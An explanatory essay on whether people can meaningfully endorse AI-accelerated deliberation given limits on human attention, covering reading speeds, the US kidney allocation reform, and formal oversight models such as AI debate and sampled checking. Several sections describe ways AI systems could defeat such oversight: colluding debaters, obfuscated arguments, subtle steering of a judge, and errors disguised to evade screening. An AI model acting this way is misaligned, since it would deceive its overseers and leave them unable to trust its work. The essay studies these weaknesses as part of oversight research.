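# Human attention as the limit on AI-accelerated deliberation

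## How fast can people deliberate when AI does the rest?

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons, alone or with others, before settling what to believe, value or do. Juries deliberate, as do committees drafting a rule and patients choosing between treatments. Much of the time goes into collecting evidence, drafting options, estimating their effects and writing down objections, rather than into the weighing itself. AI systems can now do a good deal of this supporting work in minutes. People still have to read the result, understand it and decide whether they agree, and AI does not make them read or think faster. Human attention therefore limits how far AI can speed up a deliberation that people are really part of. The question is whether people can give each decision much less attention and still approve it in a meaningful way.

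Endorsement means accepting a conclusion as one's own because of the reasons for it, which takes more than not objecting. A person is in the loop when a process waits for their judgment and can change because of it, which rules out someone who is only notified afterwards. Rubber-stamping means approving something in much the same way as one would have if it had been bad. A reviewer who passes 99 drafts out of 100 may be rubber-stamping or may be getting good drafts, and to tell which, one needs to know what the reviewer does with a bad one. An attention budget is the number of hours of careful reading and thought that a person or group has for a set of decisions.

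### Why not have AI predict the outcome?

Deliberation could go faster if AI simulated the participants. One could give a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) a description of each person, let the simulated participants argue, and adopt whatever they settle on. According to *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), this removes the limit set by human attention, but the people being simulated cannot see or correct what the system did in their name.

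*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) concludes that simulated deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind". It argues that deliberation is valuable because participants start from different perspectives, and that language models neither start with such differences nor develop them along the way. In a pilot test, giving the models varied personas did not make them behave like human groups. But this looks more like a difference of fidelity than the paper suggests, since a better model might one day show the missing variety.

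A stronger objection to simulating deliberation applies even when the simulation is accurate. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a town would approve a new zoning plan after a month of argument. The prediction may be useful to the planners, but the townspeople haven't endorsed the plan, because they haven't yet heard the arguments or been persuaded by them. People who care about endorsement therefore want to speed up the real deliberation.

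### What a slow process costs

The US system for allocating donated kidneys is a good example of careful public deliberation and the time and work it takes. The old rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. Kidneys likely to last for decades often went to people with few years to live, while young patients got short-lived ones and later needed another transplant. In 2003 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, ordered a full review. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, which went out for comment in September 2012, lists what followed: public hearings, a forum in Dallas in 2007, a request for information in 2008, a second forum in Saint Louis in 2009, a concept document in 2011, and more than 50 simulation runs. Hundreds of people took part, including patients, living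 donors and donors' relatives.

The new rules took effect on December 4, 2014. In *Time for a Change*, Formica (2014), chair of the responsible committee, called them the product of "over 10 years of work and compromise". According to the official timeline, the process took about eleven years, though writing on AI and deliberation sometimes puts it at 20.

Those years changed the result. An early design would have ranked every candidate by the years of life they stood to gain from a particular kidney. Transplant programs objected that a patient's place could change with each offer, so they could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date. The committee then considered matching donors and recipients within 15 years of age, but dropped the idea after advice that it could amount to age discrimination. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of research by the technology-policy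 scholar David Robinson, mentions a patient with polycystic kidney disease who pointed out that favoring the young penalizes people who have kept their own kidneys working longer through healthy habits, because they reach the list older. The 2012 proposal gave the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival first priority for the best fifth of kidneys, and changed less for everyone else. According to an analysis on the patient-information site Transplant Living, Black and Hispanic patients had long received a smaller share of transplants than their share of the waiting list, but no longer did after the reform.

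OPTN projected, based on a simulation, that the new rules would yield 8,380 additional years of life from each year's transplants. On that estimate, the 26 months between the proposal and the start date alone meant the loss of roughly 18,000 years of life. It would be unfair to apply the same rate to the whole eleven years, because the projection is for a design that nobody had in 2003. But the delay harmed the patients on the list (92,696 of them in July 2012) whether or not anyone could have avoided it.

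It is hard to say how much of the time went to human attention, because OPTN recorded events but not the hours people spent on them. AI could surely have run the simulations and drafted the alternatives faster. It could not have shortened the twelve-week comment period unless someone decided to give people less time, and patients still had to read a proposal before they could object to it.

### Asymmetric acceleration

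MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect delays of this kind to become much more harmful. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI can supply would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends hold. Once the AI total rivals the human total, combined effort would grow much faster, and a century's worth of technological progress could arrive in under ten years.

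MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Technology speeds up in this scenario but human thinking, talking and learning do not, which they call "asymmetric acceleration". If everything ran ten times faster, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course and just finish sooner. The scenario is equivalent to a century with the ordinary amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

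Institutional procedures also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, for which the key US advisory meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Nobody needed those days to think about the vaccine, though a notice period does give outsiders a chance to prepare.

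The thought experiment assumes that human decision-making stays at a fixed speed, which one might challenge. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that very capable AI advisers could help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to determine the pace. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* treats the same worry as an engineering task. It proposes building tools now so that people's ability to understand and steer the world grows faster than their ability to disrupt it. The piece is based on an October 2025 talk by the head of a company that makes AI tools for interpreting scientific literature, who answers the title question with "I don't know". Others would rather slow events down, and some philosophers propose a "long reflection" in which humanity takes its time before doing anything irreversible. When events can't be slowed, it matters how much human time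 a decision needs, and part of that can be measured.

### How much a person can read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Silent reading of English non-fiction averaged 238 words a minute, and most adults fall between 175 and 300. That average is lower than the 300 that textbooks had repeated for decades. Brysbaert traces the textbook number partly to short tests on easy material and to a much-cited table of ten readers, who seem to have been MIT undergraduates.

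At 238 words a minute, reading a million words takes 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. It takes 95 hours at the slow end of the normal range of reading speeds and 56 at the fast end. A 10,000-word summary takes 42 minutes. Current AI systems can easily produce a million words, for example by having a hundred agents each write a 10,000-word report.

These figures are probably too optimistic for someone who has to approve what they read. The participants were mostly university students, and in one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students read 248 words a minute and the others 218. Older adults and people reading in a second language are also slower. Brysbaert left out experiments in which people studied a text to retain its facts, which is closer to what a conscientious reviewer does. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put reading to pass a multiple-choice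 test at 200 words a minute and reading to memorize at 138. Brysbaert doubts that readers have distinct "gears" of this sort, but if Carver's lower figure is even roughly right for close study, the million words takes about 120 hours, not including time spent stopping to think.

*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research behind speed-reading courses and apps and finds a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A reader who goes from 250 words a minute to 500 or 750 is unlikely to understand the text as well as before. This is partly because the eye sees only a few letters clearly at each stop and needs time to move to the next. But the paper concludes that language skill is central to reading speed, so the way to read faster with full understanding is to read a lot and build vocabulary, which takes time.

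Skimming is two to four times faster than reading, so it would cut the time for the million words to roughly 18 to 35 hours, but with lower comprehension. It works well for finding a particular piece of information or getting the general idea. It may therefore help a reviewer decide where to read carefully, but it is a poor basis for approving the whole text.

The same arithmetic limits groups even more. In *The Chairman's Problem* (1961), the French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel imagines a chair who wants to give everyone at a three-hour meeting equal time to speak before a vote. With 12 participants, each gets 15 minutes. With 5,400, each gets two seconds, which de Jouvenel calls absurd.

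Writing gets around the shortage of speaking time, because 5,400 people can all write at once, but everyone's contributions still take time to read. If each person submits 100 words, reading them all takes 38 hours. AI can sort and summarize the submissions very quickly, and systems that draft a common position from thousands of opinions already exist. But as Low and colleagues observe, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so AI speeds up the mediator without reducing the work for anyone else.

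### The speed-up formula

Computer engineers have a rule for this situation, Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, carries the rule over to work that people share with AI, with human judgment as the part that stays slow. Let h be the share of the total time that people need, and let k be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

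1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

In a 100-hour deliberation, people might spend 30 hours reading, discussing and deciding, while the other 70 go on research, drafting and analysis. The human share, h, is then 0.3. If AI does the other work 100 times faster, the 70 hours shrink to 0.7 and the total falls to 30.7 hours, making the process only 3.3 times faster. Even faster AI can't raise the speed-up above 1/h, which also rounds to 3.3. If the human part shrinks tenfold as well, from 30 hours to 3, the total falls to 3.7 hours and the speed-up is 27.

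| Human hours | Other hours | Total hours | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 7 (10 times faster) | 37 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.7 (100 times faster) | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0 (instant) | 30 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 (100 times faster) | 3.7 | 27 |

As the table shows, cutting the human part tenfold without AI makes the process only 1.4 times faster, which hardly seems worth the risk of a careless decision. Once AI has done its share, people account for 98% of the remaining time, and the same cut makes the process more than eight times faster. The temptation to hurry people therefore grows as AI improves, even though the reasons for giving them time haven't changed.

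The formula assumes that the stages follow one another, but in real deliberations they can overlap. If people read early drafts while the AI works on later ones, the whole process takes less time, though still at least the 30 human hours. Adding readers does not reduce that minimum if each of them has to read everything. Dividing the reading can reduce it, but each reader then has to trust the others about the parts they did not read.

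It also treats the amount of human work as fixed, which is the weaker assumption, because people tend to produce more drafts when drafting takes less effort. In Liang's model, human effort has four parts: telling the AI what one wants, checking what it did, correcting its mistakes, and breaking the job into pieces. A better AI lowers the effort per decision, but each part still grows in proportion to the number of decisions in the task. In one of Liang's simulations, where the AI could not predict what the person wanted in 30% of decisions, switching to a much more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. An organization that responded by taking on three times as many decisions would end up with more human work than it started with.

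Liang acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions, calling the calculation "essentially bookkeeping", and lists the conditions under which it would fail. One is that a machine can check whether the output is correct, as with software that has good tests. Another is that the AI learns what the person wants as it goes. A third, which seems especially relevant to deliberation, is that one high-level choice can settle many smaller ones. When the kidney committee gave up on age matching, nobody needed to read the next draft of the age-matching rules. Putting such choices to people early could save them a lot of reading, with no obvious loss in the quality of their judgment.

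AI can lengthen the wait for human review even when it reduces the average time people spend on each task. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts while other tasks wait their turn. Most drafts take less time to check than the task would have taken by hand, but some contain errors that slip through and return later as long repair jobs. The average human time per task falls, but very long jobs become more common, and waiting times depend on both. As an invented example, suppose four tasks an hour arrive at random for a single reviewer, and each takes ten minutes by hand. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of ten minutes. Suppose AI then drafts everything, so that nine tasks in ten need three minutes of checking and the other needs an hour of repairs. The average time per task falls to 8.7 minutes, but the average wait rises to 29 minutes.

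In the model in *Queue & AI*, when attention is scarce, every extra minute a reviewer spends on one draft keeps all the others waiting, so it may be sensible to check each draft less carefully when the queue is long. However quickly the AI writes drafts, it relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing and the expected repairs take less time than doing the work by hand.

### Getting from thirty hours to three

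Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that the most important human part of deliberation is inherently slow and cannot be cut tenfold. People have to take in other people's perspectives, revise their beliefs and find terms they can accept. They say this work "cannot be compressed" without losing the change in preferences that makes deliberation valuable to a democracy. In their view, AI should make information easier to access and leave the thinking to people.

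This is a strong empirical claim. Evidence that people change their minds over a long discussion does not establish that they need all of the hours. But the distinction Enríquez and colleagues make between access and thinking is useful, because the 30 human hours surely include some of each. Suppose people spend half of those hours finding relevant passages, decoding jargon and reading repeated points. If AI removed all of that work and left the other 15 hours, the total would be 15.7 hours and the speed-up 6.4. That is about twice the speed-up from faster drafting alone, but well short of 27. Reaching 27 would require cutting the time people spend thinking, or showing that less of it was necessary than people supposed.

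There are broadly three ways to try.

- **Shorten the text.** Thirty hours is enough to read about 430,000 words once, and three hours is enough for 43,000. AI can write the shorter version. The readers lose whatever it leaves out, and they may have no way of knowing what that was.
- **Delegate to a proxy**, meaning a person, panel or AI agent that deliberates or decides on someone else's behalf. The three hours then go on choosing the proxy, telling it what one cares about and looking over what it did. Low and colleagues built a public platform on this plan, where an AI agent interviews its user and then takes part in discussions while the user is away. What the user gives up is the chance to change their own mind by hearing the argument, and the agent may not say what they would have said.
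- **Check selectively.** People read a tenth of the material with full care, picking it at random or going where the stakes or the disagreements are greatest, and take the remainder on trust. Any flaw in the unread nine-tenths gets through, unless something in the part they read gives it away.

Combining approaches is probably sensible. For example, a citizen might read a summary, look up two of its claims in the full record and leave the technical annex to a panel.

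The formula gives 27 for each of these, provided the human part takes only three hours. It also gives 27 for someone who scrolls through the documents for three hours and then clicks "approve". It measures hours, not what people understood in them, so it can't be used to judge how much the missing 27 hours would have contributed. In the kidney case, one would want to know whether the patient with polycystic kidney disease would still have noticed, with a tenth of the material, that the draft penalized people for looking after themselves.

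## Formal models of how little a person needs to check

Selective checking has the most developed theory of the three ways to save attention, and the theory shows that a person can sometimes check far less than the tenth of the material read in the example. Mathematicians have proved that, under the right conditions, a person can settle a dispute about a million-step calculation by looking at a single step. How often real deliberations meet those conditions is an open question.

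### Two AIs and a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge only has to choose between two answers, not solve the problem. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent can attack a lie at its weakest point.

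The proposal came with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with time for only a modest calculation can correctly decide any PSPACE problem by listening to two ideal debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. An example is working out who wins a game of Hex on a huge board if both sides play perfectly.

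The ideal debaters in that result have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead assumes that the honest debater can do only a realistic amount of computing, and counts how often the judge must ask for a human judgment. Its motivating example is an AI that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying lawyers to read every draft in full would be far too expensive. The paper proves that when two AIs compete to persuade the judge, solutions that "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify need only a constant number of human judgments, so the number need not grow with the length of the contract.

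A constant number of answers can still be large. It is small if everyone would answer each question the same way. If people's answers vary, the debaters argue about what share of people would say yes, and the judge has to estimate that share by asking repeatedly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives this version of the protocol with its constants. Even when the final answer is not very sensitive to individual judgments, the judge needs at least 20 million answers to the one disputed question under its formula. A tighter proof could surely lower that number, but the judge has to detect differences of a sixth of a percentage point, and an ordinary opinion poll needs about 350,000 respondents for a margin of error that small.

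The 2023 paper also intends people to make these judgments during training, where they shape how the system argues. Once the system is in use, the two AIs still debate contracts, but no human takes part, and the first AI's answer stands unless the second objects.

### One step out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work more finely. Two debaters argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about some input. A valid debate procedure must let the honest debater secure the right verdict whatever the other one does. The question's "debate query complexity" is the number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, under the valid procedure that requires the least reading. The total length of the messages doesn't count, because machines write them.

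The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a calculation of 1,048,576 steps (2 to the power of 20) settles the question, and each step combines two earlier values into a new one. Call the debaters Alice and Bob.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step, ending with her answer.
2. Bob either accepts all of it or gives the number of one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
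3. The judge reads that number, looks up the step's result and its two inputs, and checks them. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong too, because correct steps from the correct input would have led to the correct answer. Bob can find a wrong step by redoing the calculation. If Alice made no mistakes, every step Bob could point to will pass. The judge needs 20 bits to read the step's number and three more for the three values, or 23 in all. The general bound is

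log₂(number of steps) + 3

so doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. A calculation a thousand times longer takes about 33.

It is hard to do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits under any procedure, and choosing them at random saves at most a few. A logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

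But 23 bits is a poor measure of a person's time. The proof assumes that everyone knows the structure of the calculation beforehand, which means the judge has already accepted that this calculation answers the question. For a simulation of kidney transplants, the judge could need days to agree that the program models the right patients and counts the right outcomes. Each step of an ordinary argument also takes more work to check than a step of a computer's calculation. To judge whether clause 9 of a contract contradicts clause 14, a person has to read and understand both. Still, if that takes ten minutes, it is far less than the 70 hours needed to read a million words.

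The saving depends on the claim splitting into steps that a person could check, the honest side being able to find the error, and the judge checking the disputed step correctly. On the first condition, the 2023 paper says that the AI must write out its reasoning in a form that people could judge through careful analysis, and calls this a key requirement and limitation. Some claims are hard to split this way. For example, every clause of a contract may be reasonable while the contract as a whole is unfair, so Bob has no single clause to point to.

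### When the honest side cannot find the error

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing where her argument goes wrong. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Beth Barnes wrote about it in 2020. Suppose Alice presents 10,000 plausible steps, one of which is false. If Bob has to guess which one, he has one chance in 10,000 of being right, so the judge will almost certainly see him attack a sound step and rule for Alice. A rule against long arguments wouldn't solve this, because some true conclusions need long arguments, and a dishonest Bob could claim that those also contain an error he can't find.

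Obfuscation isn't a problem in cross-examination when Bob can redo the whole calculation. For other cases, a 2025 proposal called prover-estimator debate lets the second AI give a probability for each part of the argument instead of having to name the false one. According to Holland and colleagues, honest debaters can then win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The problem remains open for arguments that don't meet this condition.

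All of this assumes that one of the two AIs is honest. If both have the same blind spot, or collude, Bob raises no objection and a false answer wins. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an honest AI. It relies on the fact that whoever runs an AI can save and restore its state. The checker asks the AI about one part of its work, restores the saved state and asks about another part. The AI can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them unless it has stored notes elsewhere.

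Their method works only when changing a small fraction of the individual judgments would not change the calculation's result. A false result then requires many false judgments, and a random sample will probably include one. If changing 1% of the judgments could never alter the result, checking 300 at random catches a false result about 95% of the time. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human judge, Guan and colleagues needed a median of about 76 judgments, while the largest calculation used 67 million.

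An average of thousands of expert ratings has this robustness. A contract that one comma can ruin lacks it, and deliberations often do too. For example, the kidney committee gave up on age matching after advice on a single legal point, which a random sample of the arguments for age matching could easily have missed.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In cross-examination the verdict depends on a single check, so a judge who gets 2% of such checks wrong could give the wrong verdict in 2% of debates. Three judges who vote and err independently would reduce that to about 0.1%. But judges' mistakes are often not independent, because a dishonest Alice can choose where to put her error and will look for a step that misleads nearly everyone in the same way.

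Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September, build the checker's mistakes into the model. There is no opponent here. One AI defends a claim, and a person asks it for details and checks them. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly executed check, and c the lowest chance that the person executes the check properly. A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most

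1 − c(1 − q)

These probabilities multiply across rounds, so each additional check makes a false claim less likely to get through. But a true claim must also pass every round, and the person could mistakenly reject it in any of them.

In one example, a properly executed check catches a false claim at least 80% of the time. The person has a 98.5% chance of executing the first check correctly, and this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. If the aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, any number of checks from two to eleven is enough to meet both targets. A single check could let too many false claims through, while twelve could lead the person to reject too many true ones.

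The same model shows how much checking an opponent can save. An organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts, and there are 1,000 requirements it could violate. If it violates exactly one and the organizer checks requirements at random, allowing repeats, it takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Going through the whole list once would take only 1,000. If the organizer also gets 2% of the checks wrong and each mistake counts against the schedule, a schedule without conflicts has practically no chance of passing all 3,000. If an opponent who knows where the conflict is points it out, the organizer needs to make only one comparison.

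Breaking a review into small pieces can help when the whole is too hard to check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a claimed matrix product, multiplying the matrices in full and running five quick randomized tests. Their target is to let through at most 5% of false products. Mistakes in the full multiplication could let through 6.2%, while the five tests let through at most 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of correct products. However, they assumed the difficulty of each task rather than measuring it, and the full multiplication also meets the target when they halve its assumed difficulty. Their simulations used AI models in both roles, including the checker's, so they don't estimate how reliable human checkers are. They also mention a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts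 were unreliable.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Holland and colleagues point out that even when all the conditions hold and the judge reaches the right verdict, the winning AI may have steered the judge on some other matter. In their example, AIs debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The AI that correctly argues it is unsafe picks its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It could have won just as well with other evidence, and the rules only test whether its claims about safety are accurate.

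In the formal version, the AI shifts each probability it reports by an amount too small for the opponent to challenge. Over many rounds, these shifts can add up to a clear signal. One remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average shift over a series of rounds. Averaging over a hundred rounds exposes shifts a tenth the size, but the judge then has to audit all hundred, which uses up some of the attention that debate was supposed to save.

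The theorem is about the information in the transcript, not whether people would notice what it implies. A judge who reads only 23 bits can learn at most 23 bits of information, though one bit is enough to point to a culprit. The risk is greater for people who follow the whole debate to understand the issue, as participants in a public deliberation presumably would.

### Screening before checking

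Without an opponent to point out errors, a reviewer can have AI rank the material and then check whatever comes out on top. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much this can help. Imagine a set of AI-written reports containing 10,000 claims, of which a reviewer has time to check 100 thoroughly. The model has four main quantities:

- **p** is the share of claims worth checking, for example because they contain an error that would change the decision.
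- **J** measures, in bits, how much the screening score reveals about whether a claim is worth checking.
- **K** is the number of claims screened.
- **B** is the number of claims checked.

If each worthwhile check yields an amount of information I, the total gain is at most

I × B × (p + 0.59 √(JK/B))

The part in parentheses is the hit rate, the share of checked claims that turn out to have been worth checking. Suppose p is 0.01, so that 100 of the 10,000 claims contain a serious error, and J is 0.001 bits, which is a very weak score, since a perfect one would carry 0.08 bits. With K at 10,000 and B at 100, the square root is 0.32 and the hit rate is at most about 20%, compared with 1% for claims picked at random. Even poor screening could therefore, in principle, let the reviewer find up to about twenty times as many serious errors in the same time.

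In practice the benefit would be much smaller. The formula gives an upper limit, which is loose when errors are rare. Calculated directly from the definition of J, the hit rate for the best possible score of this strength is about 6.5%. If the scores follow a bell curve, You's approximation for weak screening gives a hit rate of only about 2%.

| How the reviewer picks 100 claims | Errors found, out of 100 |
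|---|---|
| At random | 1 |
| By a weak score that follows a bell curve | about 2 |
| By the best possible score of the same strength | 6 or 7 |
| Upper limit from the formula | about 20 |
| By a perfect score | 100 |

The shape of the distribution matters because the reviewer sees only the highest-scoring claims. Screening more claims helps only by raising the top scores, and on a bell curve they rise slowly. The top 1% of scores average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01% average 4.0. If the reviewer can check 100 claims, a tool would therefore have to screen a million claims instead of 10,000 to increase the benefit of screening by half. Light-tailed distributions like this one give only logarithmic gains. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few claims score far above the rest, and the same hundredfold increase might triple the benefit. A screening tool is thus most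 useful if it occasionally finds a claim that is almost certainly wrong, even if it is no better than other tools on the typical claim.

Several people can share the work, because B is the total number of checks a community makes and the model lets everyone use the published results. But even at the upper limit of 20%, 80 of the 100 errors would remain in the reports. Screening is a good way to learn more from a fixed number of hours, but a much weaker reason to approve everything that was not checked.

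The model also has no adversary, and You acknowledges that someone could write material designed to fool the screening. If 100 harmless claims looked more suspicious than all the others, they would take up all 100 checks and the reviewer would find nothing. An AI trained to get its drafts approved might learn to make its errors look unremarkable. Checking some claims at random would protect against both, but a smaller share of checks would find errors when nobody is cheating.

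### When checking costs more than doing

These models take the reviewer's time and skill as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask how both might change as AI takes over more work. In their model, AI does a task once that costs less than paying a person, and its cost keeps falling as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ experience

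The middle term ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost of verification because experts can often tell early how something will turn out. A firm verifies the work if doing so costs less than it is willing to pay for safety.

Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The zone grows as AI gets cheaper because human time does not. For these tasks, reducing how much people have to read solves only part of the problem. Even careful readers of the kidney proposal in 2012 would have had to wait years to learn how long the recipients lived.

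The paper calls the present arrangement, with humans in the loop, "dynamically unstable" for two main reasons. Junior staff acquire judgment by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer people will become good enough to check it. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps AI replace the experts. As experience declines, verification becomes more expensive and firms do less of it. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces people's work rather than assisting it. This suggests that junior staff are losing opportunities to learn, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become worse.

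In the core model, people gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice, and lose it at a constant rate. For any fixed division of their time, experience settles at a level that the paper proves is "globally stable", so the equations don't show instability in the usual sense, in which a small disturbance keeps growing. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Experience settles at 5 units. If AI reduces routine work to 10% of their time and practice stays at 10%, experience settles at 2 units, and verification costs two and a half times as much. That loss is serious, but it grows only if AI takes over still more of the work, and more practice can make up for it.

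The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing by checking. If an hour of checking instead taught half as much as an hour of routine work, and people who had split their time evenly between the two spent the hours AI freed up on checking, their experience would fall by 20% rather than 60%. Reviewing AI output may well teach less than that, but zero is an extreme assumption. An extension of the model even implies that losing expertise would make verification cheaper, because it assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their experience.

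Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to be a poor substitute for human checkers, because the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it may miss the same errors. Their model assumes a large penalty for this rather than deriving one. Debate also uses a second AI, but only to find an error, which a person then examines. The person's check protects against false alarms from the second AI, but not against errors that both AIs miss.

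The argument about incentives needs fewer assumptions and is more convincing. A firm that would bear 20% of a million-dollar loss has no financial reason to spend more than $200,000 to prevent it, even though society would gain from spending up to a million. Such firms will check too little however skilled their reviewers are, and cheap AI gives them more unchecked work to release. The paper therefore recommends making firms liable for the harm their AI systems cause.

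### Facts and values

All these models assume there is a fact to check. In debate, the right answer exists before the debaters begin. Zhang and colleagues explicitly restrict their model to statements that are definitely true or false. In the screening model, a thorough check reveals whether a claim was worth checking, and in the economic model, the truth eventually becomes known.

The 2023 version of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues comes closest to covering values, because it treats people's judgments about individual steps as the standard of correctness. But it assumes that the debate does not change what people would answer if asked, and people choosing between values may have no settled answer until they have deliberated. If people disagreed about how many years of life the new kidney rules would add, a judge could in principle settle it by checking one step of the simulation, but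 no step determines how much those years should count against the claim of the patient who has waited longest. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lists as an open problem how questions about human values affect the judge's workload.

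## What it takes to endorse a conclusion one has not worked through

People who can't settle a question of values by checking a single step could take the answer from someone they trust. A member of the kidney committee might ask an AI system whether expected years of life should outweigh years of waiting, and accept its answer. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, and they disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. Their disagreement bears on how much people must read before their approval counts as endorsement.

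### Can understanding be handed over?

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) starts with someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer. But if the friend says only that eating them is wrong, and she believes it without looking for reasons, something seems to be missing, even if the friend is right. Hills calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony". It is puzzling that relying on it seems inadequate, because the listener apparently gains knowledge, and people don't usually turn knowledge down.

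The answer Hills gives, which goes back to her *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that the listener doesn't understand why the verdict is true. Call the verdict p and the reason for it q. Someone who understands why p can usually:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain it in their own words
- work out p from q
- work out a similar verdict, p′, from a similar reason, q′
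- give q as the reason when told p
- give q′ as the reason when told p′

These are skills that, like swimming, usually take practice, so people don't acquire them just by hearing the verdict. The ones involving p′ and q′ matter most in a deliberation, because they let people handle cases nobody has explained to them. A committee member who knew only that experts thought it fair to favor the young would probably have missed the point about healthy habits raised by the patient with polycystic kidney disease. Hills also thinks understanding matters morally. Shopkeepers who give the right change only because someone told them to are doing the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

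Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on moral testimony all the time and often should. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would benefit from a yes, so they distrust their own judgment and ask a friend. Thinking longer might only help them rationalize what they want. Sliwa explains the cases that seem odd in other ways. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer. The meat-eater's mistake is to rely on one friend when other friends, just as thoughtful, would have told her the opposite. She is like the owner of a disputed Monet who tries to settle whether it is genuine by picking one of the experts to believe.

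Others take a position between these two or favor deference more strongly. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) suggests that deferring may almost always be right when finding out for oneself is burdensome, though knowing without deferring would be better still. Hills herself accepts that some people do best to find a good adviser and follow the advice. The two sides therefore disagree less about what people should do than about what is ideal.

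Deference is probably enough for a nurse who needs to know tonight whether an established rule on consent covers her patient, because she has to act and most well-informed people would give her the same answer. Deference isn't enough for the committee that writes the rule. People deliberate mainly about questions on which thoughtful people disagree, and by Sliwa's own argument nobody should settle those by adopting one adviser's answer. A more capable AI adviser doesn't solve this problem unless people can tell that it is right about the disputed question.

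Understanding may be easier to pass on than Hills suggests. In an example from Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Sascha already believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, and can say why. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that he shouldn't, because they're really smart. That one short sentence is enough for him to understand why he shouldn't eat them. His sister arguably supplied only a fact about animals, which everyone agrees he can take on trust. Boyd's second example involves a moral claim. A girl who knows why it is wrong to hit her sister learns from her mother that hitting her brother is just as wrong, and she can fit this claim to reasons she already has.

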